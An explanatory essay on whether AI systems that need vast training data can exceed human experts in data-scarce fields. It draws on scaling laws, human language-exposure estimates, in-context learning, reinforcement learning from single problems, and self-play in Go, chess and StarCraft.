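# Whether AI that needs vast amounts of data can surpass humans in fields where data are scarce

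## The question, and what makes a field short of data

Most of today's AI systems are neural networks, programs that learn skills from examples and generally need far more examples than a person would. Researchers call this weak *sample efficiency*, a term for how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. The weakness has hardly mattered in some fields. Computers passed the best human players of chess and Go long ago, and Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that a mathematician working with the AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Laboratory science has moved more slowly. In September 2026, Hall reported in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 41 percent of 637 surveyed scientists had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

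An economist who led the survey gave Hall one reason for the difference: a mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, but a biologist who predicts what a protein does has to make the protein and test it in a living system. Zitnik (2026) makes the same distinction in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*. Checking a candidate answer in mathematics costs almost nothing, while a biomedical test is slow and expensive and answers only part of the question. Can a learner that needs vast amounts of data become a better researcher than any human when each observation takes weeks or costs millions of dollars, or does its poor sample efficiency prevent that?

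### How a neural network learns

A neural network uses a long chain of arithmetic to turn numbers that encode a sentence, an image or a board position into a prediction. The arithmetic combines these inputs with many internal numbers called *weights*. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. For each example, the training program measures the loss, which is the distance between the prediction and the right answer, and calculates whether a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. It then moves each weight a little in whichever direction lowers the loss. A weight w becomes w − η · ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The steps have to be small because a large one would fit the latest example at the expense of what the network had learned from earlier ones. This is partly why training needs so many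 examples.

For a language model such as Claude, the examples come from text. Developers split the text into *tokens*, units of roughly three quarters of an English word, and train the network to predict the next token across much of what people have written. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes the usual sequence as this pretraining followed by several rounds of fine-tuning on narrower material, which results in a model with frozen weights. Such a model can still learn from its current input, for instance from a worked example in the user's question. This *in-context learning* doesn't change the weights, so the model doesn't retain what it learned once the input is gone.

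A growing share of the fine-tuning is *reinforcement learning*, or training by trial and reward. Each complete attempt the model makes at a task is called a *rollout*. A *checker* determines whether the attempt succeeded. It may be the rules of a game, a proof-checking program, a software test or a laboratory experiment. Training then adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel treats this as a way of manufacturing data, in which developers use computing power and a checker to find good attempts, then train the model to predict them.

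Patel notes that one common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might work a textbook problem once or twice. Each attempt's effect on the weights is proportional to r_i − r̄, where r_i is the reward for attempt i and r̄ is the average reward in the group. When every attempt fails, all of these differences are zero and the model learns nothing, so it needs some chance of success before training begins.

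If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success on each attempt, it needs a thousand attempts, on average, to succeed once. When a program can check the results and each attempt uses a cent of computing, the search costs ten dollars. If each attempt is a three-week laboratory experiment, a thousand of them in a row take about 58 years. Running the experiments in parallel would take less time but would still mean paying for all of them.

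### Measuring sample efficiency

For a given task and acceptable error rate ε, a learner's n(ε) is the smallest number of examples it needs to bring its error on new cases down to ε or below. Of two learners, the one with the smaller n(ε) is more sample-efficient at that task and error rate. Applying this definition requires deciding which examples count. A chemist who masters a new technique in three tries has already had twenty years of schooling, and a language model that handles a new task after three examples has already been trained on most of the internet.

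A small experiment with the number game shows the gap in in-context learning. A player sees one or more numbers that fit a hidden rule and judges which other numbers fit it too. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people generalise from a single number, using rules and similarity, whereas a GPT model rarely went beyond the number it had seen and needed several examples to generalise. The gap is far larger for training from scratch. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) estimates that a small language model trains on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a child takes in by the age of 13.

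Learning theory doesn't limit machines to this level. Genewein and colleagues describe an ideal learner, Solomonoff induction, which starts with every computable hypothesis about the world, gives more weight to simpler ones, and adjusts the weights after each observation. Averaged over all computable worlds, it makes the fewest mistakes of any predictor. No computer can run it, so it is only an upper bound on performance. Even this learner makes mistakes until it has seen enough data to rule out the wrong hypotheses. Scarce data therefore limit every learner, including humans, and if they keep a machine below the best humans, it must be because the machine learns less efficiently than those humans do.

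### What it would mean to surpass humans

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three ways a mind could exceed ours. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. A *quality superintelligence* is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, compares the three to a baker who improves by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or, in the case of quality, baking better ones. Bostrom compares the quality difference to the gap between humans and other animals, which no amount of extra time would close.

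The distinction between speed and intelligence matters where observations are scarce. Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) considers what happens when an agent speeds up and its surroundings do not. The agent can reason longer about each observation, and so decides better, but it receives no more observations than before. Copying a model has a similar limitation. A thousand copies can read a thousand papers in an afternoon, but they must wait as long as a single copy would for the results of a clinical trial. Hutter concedes that speed and intelligence are hard to separate, since thinking longer about the same evidence is itself a way of being cleverer.

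Some researchers suspect that present methods can deliver only speed and memory. Genewein and colleagues call this possibility the abstraction barrier. A system that learns mainly from human writing may only recombine human concepts and never form new ones from raw observation. They think it very unlikely that a modern model trained only on text from before Newton would reason its way to general relativity. That seems right, but no person of that period could have done so either, because they lacked the necessary calculus and measurements. The thought experiment is therefore better evidence about the data than about the learner.

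Bostrom was describing a mind superior to humans in nearly every domain. The narrower question is whether, in a single field, an AI system with the same observations as the best specialist would show better judgment, for example by choosing more informative experiments and drawing sounder conclusions from them.

### Four kinds of scarcity

A *data-scarce field* is one in which new observations are few, slow or expensive to obtain. That covers several different troubles, with different remedies.

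The simplest reason a field is short of data is that few or no records exist, sometimes because the events are rare or nobody wrote them down. In the Transformer article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the governance institute GovAI, argues that much of the skill of running a research programme or a chip factory exists only in the heads of the people who do it. Companies could record it, but Reed expects that even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, the recordings would take months to become useful.

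New observations can also be expensive to collect. The Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive and mostly handle certain kinds of chemistry, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate. Noise adds to the expense because measurements have to be repeated. When measurement errors are independent, the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements, so halving the uncertainty takes four times as many.

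Delay is a separate problem, because money often cannot remove it. Transformer gives the example of anti-ageing medicines, where an AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which ones work. Long delays also limit how often a researcher can use one result to plan the next experiment. If each answer takes five years, a forty-year career has room for eight rounds of experiments, however many trials run in parallel in each round.

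Finally, some situations cannot be repeated. A central bank that raises interest rates sees what follows, but it cannot go back and see what would have happened if it had left them alone. GRPO and similar methods need a *replayable task*, one that a program can reset and attempt many times in parallel, because they compare many attempts from the same starting point. Laboratories can partly recreate a starting point by using cell lines and inbred mice, but economists mostly cannot.

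These problems can occur separately. Astronomers have enormous archives but cannot repeat a supernova. Mathematicians have no record of a proof of an open conjecture, but attempting one takes few resources, the attempt can be checked quickly, and failure does no damage. A lack of existing data alone therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a system that needs a lot of data will struggle.

### The argument for a ceiling

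The case that such learners cannot surpass people in data-scarce fields runs as follows:

1. Present AI systems need many examples to learn each skill.
2. Research at the frontier of a data-scarce field offers few examples.
3. No substitute supplies the missing examples.
4. Therefore these systems cannot exceed the best humans in such a field.

Premise 2 is true almost by definition. Premise 1 describes current systems and could stop being true. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the organisation Forethought, told Transformer that he expects AI to find more efficient ways of learning fairly soon, and humans are proof that such ways exist. Reed replies that efficiency cannot help with data that do not exist, either because the knowledge is tacit or because nobody has run the studies. Tacit knowledge is the stronger objection, because human experts have it and the machine does not. Studies that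 nobody has run are missing for the experts too, so their absence may slow a machine's progress without putting it behind.

Premise 3 is where most of the disagreement lies, and AI developers have three substitutes in view:

- **Practice against a checker:** the system generates its own examples by attempting tasks and learning from the attempts that the checker accepts.
- **Practice in a simulator:** the system rehearses inside a program that predicts what the world would do in response to each action.
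- **Transfer:** the system brings knowledge from other fields, so that it needs fewer examples from the new one.

Transfer is the hardest of these to measure, but *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) proposes a method. The experimenter trains an ordinary learning algorithm on more and more observations from the field until its predictions are at least as accurate as those of a language model that has seen none of them. The smallest number of observations needed is the language model's *equivalent sample size*, the amount of field data that its general knowledge replaces. This number depends on the algorithm chosen for comparison, the prediction problem and the wording of the prompt. It should be finite in most cases, according to the paper, because a flexible algorithm eventually overtakes the model when given enough field data. Transfer therefore gives the model a finite head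 start, which may be large in a field where even specialists have seen little data.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed doubt that synthetic data (data generated by a model or simulator rather than recorded from the world) can make up for the shortage. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they call it "a big mistake" because the world is vastly more complex than any simulator. They have a stake in the answer, since they have founded a company to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sceptics in Transformer add that a model needs realistic data about a messy environment to understand it, but can't generate such data until it does. Genewein and colleagues are more hopeful. They think simulation and self-generated data may reduce the shortage to something that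 slows progress without stopping it, though they also expect that people will be able to confirm new ideas about the physical world only as fast as they can run experiments.

Premises 1 and 3 are both claims about what happens when people build these systems and try them, so general argument does little to resolve the dispute. People have now tried them in areas including board games, mathematics, fusion reactors, laboratory biology and AI research itself. A system that outdid the best specialists in a data-scarce field would refute at least one of the two premises. It would matter which one, because success through a good simulator would not refute premise 1 and would give little reason to expect success in fields where nobody knows how to build a simulator.

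## Learning language: how much more data models need than people

Language is a good test of premise 1, the claim that present AI systems need many examples to learn each skill, because we can count the words that people and models learn from. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, published in June 2026, Patel assumes that people hear or read about 2,000 words an hour. At sixteen waking hours a day, a person would take in about 200 million words by age eighteen. The most capable language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

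At three quarters of a word per token, the 200 million words a person takes in by adulthood are about 270 million tokens. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens gets about 37,000 times as much, and one trained on 100 trillion gets about 370,000 times as much. Patel calls the difference close to a millionfold, which would require about 270 trillion training tokens. The human figure is also uncertain. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 2 to 7 million words a year, or at most 126 million by age 18, which would widen the gap.

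These ratios compare how much text each learner has had, which may be more than it needed. A frontier model also learns more languages and more specialist knowledge than any one person. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition begun in 2023, makes the comparison fairer by limiting training text to either 10 million words or 100 million, the latter a little more than a child has met by the age of 13. The best entries in the first year scored higher on the competition's tests of grammar and language understanding than Llama 2, which Meta trained on trillions of words. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier et al., 2025) reports that some entries in the third round beat the earlier winners, and that the best results did not always come from the most computing.

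Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, reviewed this work and found that models trained on about as many words as a child hears generally do worse than people on tests of syntax. Such models can learn much of a language's grammar from that amount of text, but people do better even on this narrow part of language. The rules also favour the models by letting them repeat the text. Most models go through it between three and ten times, so 100 million words can become a billion words of training, while a child hears each sentence once.

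### Evolution and the senses

One objection to such comparisons is that evolution has already done most of a person's training. Patel replies that the genome is too small. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, but at two bits for each of its 3 billion base pairs, it is closer to 0.75 gigabytes. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so the genome cannot contain anything like a trained network. Patel thinks evolution found good settings for learning, such as what the brain tries to predict and what it treats as an error. That seems right, but even a short inherited program could help people learn more from every later example. This would explain why people need less data than models, but the difference would be just as large.

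Patel adds that models still need a great deal of data after pretraining. AI developers pay hundreds of specialists to produce examples for each skill they want to add, whereas an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred teachers.

Another objection is that words are a small part of what a child takes in. The 2026 LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates the rest. It assumes that one retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, and that the other eye adds only a fifth more because the two see nearly the same scene. By this estimate, a child of 12 has received about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 300 terabytes, over 200 million waking seconds. A text collection of 40 trillion tokens, at 4 bits of information each, holds 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, so the child has received about 15 times as much. The ratio falls to about 4 if one counts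 the storage that the text occupies instead of its information content.

Patel answers that people who are blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Deaf people who communicate by signing and reading also take in far fewer than 200 million words. Steven Byrnes, who thinks the brain uses much better learning algorithms than today's AI, made a similar point in the comments on the post. He estimates that more than 99 percent of sensory data is visual, yet people blind from birth are about as capable as others except where sight is directly relevant. This is strong evidence that the volume of sensory data does not explain human efficiency. Touch and movement may still matter because they help a child connect words with things, and blind children have both.

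### How far larger models could close the gap

Larger networks reach a given level of performance with less text, and the brain is larger than any of them. Patel compares the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, with the about 5 trillion parameters (another name for weights) in a frontier model. If size explained why models need more text than people, developers could remove the difference by building bigger networks.

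A formula from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, makes it possible to calculate how far that would go. They trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted the loss L to the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from a finite network, and B/D^b is the extra loss from finite data. Researchers call the formula the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model the team built with its help.

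Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed computing budget has to trade parameters against tokens. Raising N by 1 percent costs as much as raising D by 1 percent. At the best split, the two must therefore reduce the loss equally, or the developer could do better by shifting the balance. A 1 percent rise in N lowers the loss by about 0.01 × a × A/N^a, and a 1 percent rise in D lowers it by about 0.01 × b × B/D^b. Setting these equal gives

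A/N^a = (b/a) × B/D^b

The loss above E is then (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. Now let N go to infinity, so that A/N^a disappears, and call the new, smaller amount of data D′. For the loss to stay the same,

B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

and therefore

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

A, B and E have dropped out, so the saving is the same at every budget. With the original constants, a = 0.3392 and b = 0.2849, an infinitely large network needs 8.5 times less data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) that the original fitting program had stopped too early. With their corrected values, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658, the network needs 7.1 times less data. A fit in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), with a = 0.3511 and b = 0.4587, gives 6.2 times less. Patel's figure is about 10 times.

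The Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the corrected formula, an infinitely large network could match it with about 190 billion tokens, which is still 700 times what a person gets.

The calculation rests on several assumptions. As *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out, the formula treats every token as new, even when text is repeated. Its terms for network size and amount of data are separate, so it does not allow for a larger network getting more out of each token. It describes one kind of network trained in one way, and the loss is an average over all sorts of text, which does not translate directly into skill at any task. The calculation also extrapolates a long way, to an infinitely large network. Besiroglu and colleagues left out the five training runs with the fewest tokens per parameter because the formula fitted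 them badly, and a huge network trained on little text would also have very few tokens per parameter.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained networks of different sizes on only 200 million tokens, close to the amount a person learns from. Under the usual training method, a network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, probably because it memorised the text. The larger networks improved when the researchers used about 30 times the usual weight decay, which discourages memorising by constantly pulling the weights towards zero. Extrapolated to infinite size, this method needs 2.3 times less data than the usual one. Size therefore helps, but these results don't suggest that it cuts the data needed a thousandfold.

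### The case that the comparison is unfair

The LessWrong post attributes most of the gap to other causes: people bring prior knowledge to a new task, their brains are larger than the models, and companies have had little reason to make models that need less data. It also expects gains from letting models practise in simulators they have learned themselves, as game-playing systems already do.

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) provide the best evidence on prior knowledge in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. They built a platform game in which the player fetches a key and reaches a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They then varied how the game looked but kept the rules and the shortest route the same, and 120 people played each version without instructions. Players took 1.8 minutes on average to finish the original, 4.3 minutes when plain coloured blocks replaced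 the objects, and 7.7 minutes when decoy blocks also hid where the objects were. A version that hid all of these visual cues at once took 20 minutes, and its players wandered almost at random and died 40 times on average, against about 3 in the original.

Familiar cues thus sped people up about elevenfold in this game. The game was too large for the learning programs of the day, so Dubey and colleagues compared people with a machine in a simpler one. People finished it with about 3,000 key presses, or 6,500 after new textures removed some of the cues. A reinforcement learning program needed about 4 million presses for either version, which is about 1,300 times as many as people needed with the original textures and about 600 times as many as they needed with the new ones. People still knew which way the arrow keys would move them and how objects fall, so the experiment does not show how much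 of the remaining gap comes from prior knowledge and how much from a better way of learning.

Byrnes thinks the learning method matters a great deal. If experience were the whole explanation, he argues, someone could give a general learning program the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. Nobody has managed this. The post's author replied that there was a 60 percent chance that a greatly enlarged version of an existing method could learn, from about two years of driving experience, to drive as well as a person. Even if that is right, the program would need far more practice than a teenager.

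The post compares the brain's roughly 150 trillion synapses with a rumoured 10 trillion parameters for one of the largest models. It suggests that humans evolved a very large network to make the most of limited experience, because childhood could not be lengthened at will. A synapse may not correspond to one parameter. If it does, the corrected scaling law implies that a network 15 times larger than the best size for its budget would need about a quarter of the data, which would account for only a small part of the gap.

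The commercial argument is stronger than the post makes it. Text from the internet has been cheap, and a small model costs less to run than a large one, so developers often train small models on far more text than the scaling law's recommended 20 or so tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms that ratio under three ways of counting parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, at 1,875 tokens per parameter. By the corrected formula, about 85 percent of that model's avoidable loss comes from its small size, and an infinitely large network could match it with about 90 billion tokens instead of 15 trillion, less than 1/160 as many.

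That number is rough because the constants come from another company's data. It does suggest that a good part of the largest ratios comes from a choice to save money on running costs, and that this part is weak evidence of how well networks can learn. Even so, 90 billion tokens is more than 300 times as many as a person gets.

### Training on less text

Developers now have more reason to use data efficiently. According to Kim and colleagues, the amount of text on the web grows by about 3 percent a year, while the computing power companies use for pretraining quadruples each year.

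The simplest way to need less text is to reuse it. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work which found that up to four passes over the same text were nearly as good as fresh text, but that the benefit faded quickly after that. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found a similar pattern for both repetition and paraphrasing. Extra computation can substitute for missing data, but with diminishing returns.

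Kim and colleagues improved their results further by training several networks separately and averaging their predictions. Networks that start from different random weights tend to pick up different patterns, so together they make fewer mistakes. Five networks with 1.4 billion parameters each matched what the usual method would achieve with 3.75 times as much data, and the researchers estimate that larger and more numerous networks could raise this to at most 5.17 times. The gain was greater when they trained an existing model further on mathematical text. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6 percent on average across three mathematics tests, against 39.2 percent for a single model trained the standard way on 73 billion. Better settings account for some of that gain, since smaller batches and repeated passes raised a single copy's score from 30.6 to 35.8 percent on the same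 4 billion tokens.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, had a model write additional training text. They found pairs of related documents in its training data, such as a research paper and a program that implements it, and trained the model to produce one from the other. The model then wrote new documents based on the originals, and they trained a new model on the original and synthetic documents together. With 10 billion tokens of real text, adding the synthetic documents raised average accuracy on question-answering tests from 47.7 to 50.0 percent. A model with 20 times as much real text reached 53.2 percent, so the synthetic documents produced 42 percent of the gain that the extra real text did. In a larger run the share was 48 percent, though more real text helped only a little there.

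An automated check found factual errors in 15.1 percent of the synthetic documents from the smaller run and 8.7 percent of those from the larger one, compared with 1.8 percent of real documents. The method also draws out only connections already in the collection and adds no new observations. It could therefore help a chemist with a large and badly organised literature, but not one whose question nobody has studied.

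Other researchers have changed the order of training or the network itself. The LessWrong post describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2026), who first trained a network to predict patterns on a grid that follow simple hidden rules. The network then learned ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026), which covers several languages, including Czech and Albanian, reports that such a preliminary stage does not always help. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) reports that a modified network design needs less unique text than the standard one, in tests with up to 778 million parameters. These savings are all far smaller than the human advantage, and we cannot simply multiply them together, because several of them work by extracting more from the same text.

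### Learning from a few examples in one session

After training, a model can learn from little data through in-context learning. For example, a model that has never seen a particular programming tool can often use it correctly after reading the documentation once.

Nearly all language models are transformers, a network design whose central operation, attention, makes this possible. For every token in the input, the network calculates and keeps two lists of numbers, a key k and a value v. When it processes a later token i, it calculates a third list, the query q, and compares it with the key of each earlier token j. It then adds up the earlier tokens' values, weighting each in proportion to exp(q_i · k_j / √d), where d is the length of the lists, so that tokens more relevant to the current one count for more. If the input holds three solved examples, the network can combine what they have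 in common and apply it to a fourth. One hypothesis, which researchers dispute, is that attention carries out something close to gradient descent on these temporary numbers.

A few examples are enough because the model already learned the concepts in pretraining. The LessWrong post compares this to a child who hears the word "zebra" for the first time and attaches it to an animal they can already tell apart from others. In-context learning is less effective when the model lacks the concepts.

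Patel's later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, compares how much a model stores about its input with how much it stores about its training data. Llama 3 70B keeps about 320 kilobytes for each token of its input. Its weights consist of 70 billion numbers of 16 bits each, and it trained on 15 trillion tokens, so on average they can store only 0.075 bits per training token, about 35 million times less. In-context learning can therefore use a far more detailed record than the weights can hold of the training data, which has to be compressed almost to nothing.

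Storing such a record for a million tokens would take 320 gigabytes in this model, and none of it lasts beyond the session. A model can leave notes for later sessions, but Patel doubts that notes can pass on a skill, just as nobody would learn the saxophone by reading what the previous beginner wrote after a first try.

How much this limits a model in a data-scarce field depends on how much there is to remember. Two hundred experiments described in 2,000 tokens each come to 400,000 tokens, which current models can read at once before proposing the next experiment. Scarcity even helps here, because the whole record may fit in the model's context. But the model cannot use its context to retain the judgement that a specialist builds up over thousands of small decisions.

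Keeping what a model learns in a session would mean changing its weights, and ordinary training needs far more data for this than one session provides. The programming assistant Cursor does learn from its users while in service, but only to predict which edits they will accept, and it learns this from more than 400 million requests a day. It is also hard to choose what to train on. A model that learned to predict the full transcript of a working week would memorise all of it, when only a few lessons in it were worth keeping.

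Patel describes a possible solution called on-policy self-distillation. One copy of the model, the teacher, has the whole session in its input. Another copy, the student, attempts tasks without the session, and training adjusts the student's weights until its predictions match the teacher's token by token. The method needs no checker and gives feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning usually gives one score for a whole attempt. But it can pass on only what the teacher learned correctly during the session, and once the student has made a mistake, the teacher's predictions for the rest of that attempt are of little use. Patel thinks models may be learning from their work this way by the end of 2027.

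### Learning from a single problem

The largest reduction in training data seems to have come from reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters on a single problem, and its score on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 36.0 to 73.6 percent. Training on 1,209 problems gave the same score. *One Sample to Rule Them All* reports that training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology.

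Much of the ability must have been in the model already. Another problem that worked well when used alone for training was to find the wind speed that would put a certain pressure on a sail. Before this training, the model usually got every step right except the final cube root. For some other problems that Wang and colleagues tried, most of the gain may have come from the model learning the expected answer format. They also raised the MATH500 score by 27 points just by encouraging more varied output, without rewarding correct answers.

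The model also made about 1.4 million attempts at the sail problem before it began to overfit, with 1,024 attempts in each of about 1,400 training steps. The method therefore needs few problems but many attempts, and the attempts are the expensive part when each one is a laboratory experiment.

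## Go and chess: unlimited practice under exact rules

Each attempt at a board game takes very little time and computing power, so a program can make up for weak sample efficiency with practice. Go is the best-known example. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other, and stones that the opponent completely encloses come off the board. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals, by four games to one. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) recounts that DeepMind's engineers put the chance that a human would have played AlphaGo's most famous move at 1 in 10,000.

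AlphaGo first trained on 30 million moves by human experts, according to the Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days*. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and used no human games. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero beat the earlier program 100–0. Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

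### How self-play works

Both programs learn by *self-play*, competing against versions of themselves. Each uses a neural network that takes in a position and returns two things: a probability p for every legal move, and a number v between −1 and +1 that estimates how the game will end for the player to move. Training starts from random weights and repeats four steps:

1. Before each move, the program explores possible continuations with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. AlphaZero runs 800 simulations per move in training. Each simulation follows a line of play, choosing at every position the move with the highest Q + k · p · √N / (1 + n). Q is the average value found so far after that move, n is how often the search has tried it, N is the number of tries for all moves together, and k is a constant. The formula favours moves that have done well, that the network recommends, or that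 the search has neglected. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the result updates the averages along the way.
2. The share of simulations that each move received gives a new set of probabilities, π. The program picks a move according to π, then does the same for the other side, until the game ends.
3. The rules determine the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
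4. For positions from these games, training adjusts the weights w to reduce the loss (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖w‖². The first term pulls the network's estimate towards the actual result, the second pulls its proposed moves towards those the search preferred, and the third keeps the weights small.

Suppose the network assigns a 5 percent probability to a move that captures a large group three turns later. The search tries the move a few times, reaches the capture and finds good positions there. It then returns to the move more often, until the move has received perhaps 60 percent of the simulations. Training pushes the network's probability for the move from 5 percent towards 60. The next search starts closer to the right answer and can use its simulations to look further ahead, so the next round of games provides better examples.

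The program's estimates of who is winning tend to improve first for positions near the end of the game, then for earlier ones. Near the end, the search reaches finished games, which the rules score exactly. Once the network's estimates for late positions are accurate, a search that starts a few moves earlier can use them. The program needs no human games, because looking ahead requires only the rules. Even two random players produce a winner in Go, so the program can learn from the first game on.

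Improvement is not guaranteed, however. If the network misjudges a class of positions in the same way, the search averages many copies of the same mistake, and training may reinforce it. As a partial safeguard, AlphaGo Zero required a new network to win 55 percent of its games against the best earlier one before it could generate training games. AlphaZero dropped this test and updated a single network continuously.

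### How much practice it took

AlphaGo Zero's training time and number of games come from Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*, and its match result comes from the AlphaGo Zero paper. AlphaZero's figures come from the AlphaZero paper. Each match had 100 games.

| Program and game | Training games | Training time | Match result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 4.9 million | 3 days | 100–0 against AlphaGo |
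| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 60–40 against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

Stockfish, a champion chess program, and Elmo, a champion shogi program, relied on human knowledge of their games. AlphaZero trained quickly because it used 5,000 specialised chips to play about 1,400 chess games a second.

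A professional who played two serious games a day for forty years, a generous estimate, would finish about 29,000. AlphaZero played about 700 times as many games of Go and 1,500 times as many of chess. In Go, it surpassed the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee after 165,000 of its 700,000 training steps. If it played at a steady rate, that took about 5 million games of Go, or 170 forty-year careers at the professional's pace. Byrnes argues that the number of games is essential to understanding AlphaZero, even if a later program could play most of them inside a learned model of the game.

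AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining 80,000 chess positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, so it must have chosen far better which positions to examine. Even without search, KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns in a similar way, plays about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players. Within these games, a learner that needed hundreds of lifetimes of practice became something like Bostrom's quality superintelligence through self-play.

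KataGo's developer also reduced the amount of practice the program needs. AlphaZero learns one result from each game, whereas KataGo also learns to predict who will own each point of the board, which gives it up to 361 more answers to learn from. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) reports that this and other changes made KataGo several orders of magnitude more efficient than earlier programs of its kind.

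### StarCraft and the need for human games

StarCraft II is harder to learn from scratch. Players build bases and armies in real time, see only what is near their own units, and take thousands of actions in a game of about ten minutes. Each step offers roughly 10²⁶ possible choices. A program that acts at random will almost never build aircraft and then use them well, since that requires a long, precise sequence of actions. If it builds aircraft but uses them badly, it loses, and training makes it less likely to build them again.

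DeepMind's AlphaStar therefore began with human play. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how the program first learned to predict people's actions in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 percent. Imitation alone put it above 84 percent of players. It then trained for 44 days in a league of programs, some of which existed only to find weaknesses in the others, and finished above 99.8 percent of ranked players. This was professional level but not superhuman, since AlphaStar's highest rating was 6,275 and a professional on the team had 6,336.

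The researchers also ran shorter training with and without the human games, rating the program on a scale where one that never acts scores 0. The program reached 1,540 when it used human data in every way they had devised. It reached only 149 when it used none, compared with 418 for the game's own "very easy" computer opponent. Longer training might have raised the lower score, but the difference is very large.

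The LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* puts the human games at about 18 years of play and the self-play that followed at 13,300 years. The human games made up little more than a thousandth of the total, but training failed without them. They gave the program strategies good enough for self-play to improve on. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of imitation works only where a large archive of demonstrations exists, which many data-scarce fields lack.

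### What exact rules supply

Self-play gets four things from the rules of a game that a laboratory scientist would have to pay for or do without:

- An exact simulator. The program knows what position every move leads to, so a line of play that it explores in search is as reliable as one played on the board.
- A certain verdict. The result of a finished game is never noisy, so the program never has to repeat a game to find out who won.
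- Instant reset. A game is a replayable task, and any position in it can serve as the starting point.
- An opponent of matching strength. Because the opponent improves at the same rate, the program wins about half its games and never runs out of problems at the right level.

AlphaStar also had a working copy of the game, a clear winner in each game and well-matched opponents, yet it still needed human examples. These conditions make practice plentiful, but a learner must also be able to find good strategies by trial and error.

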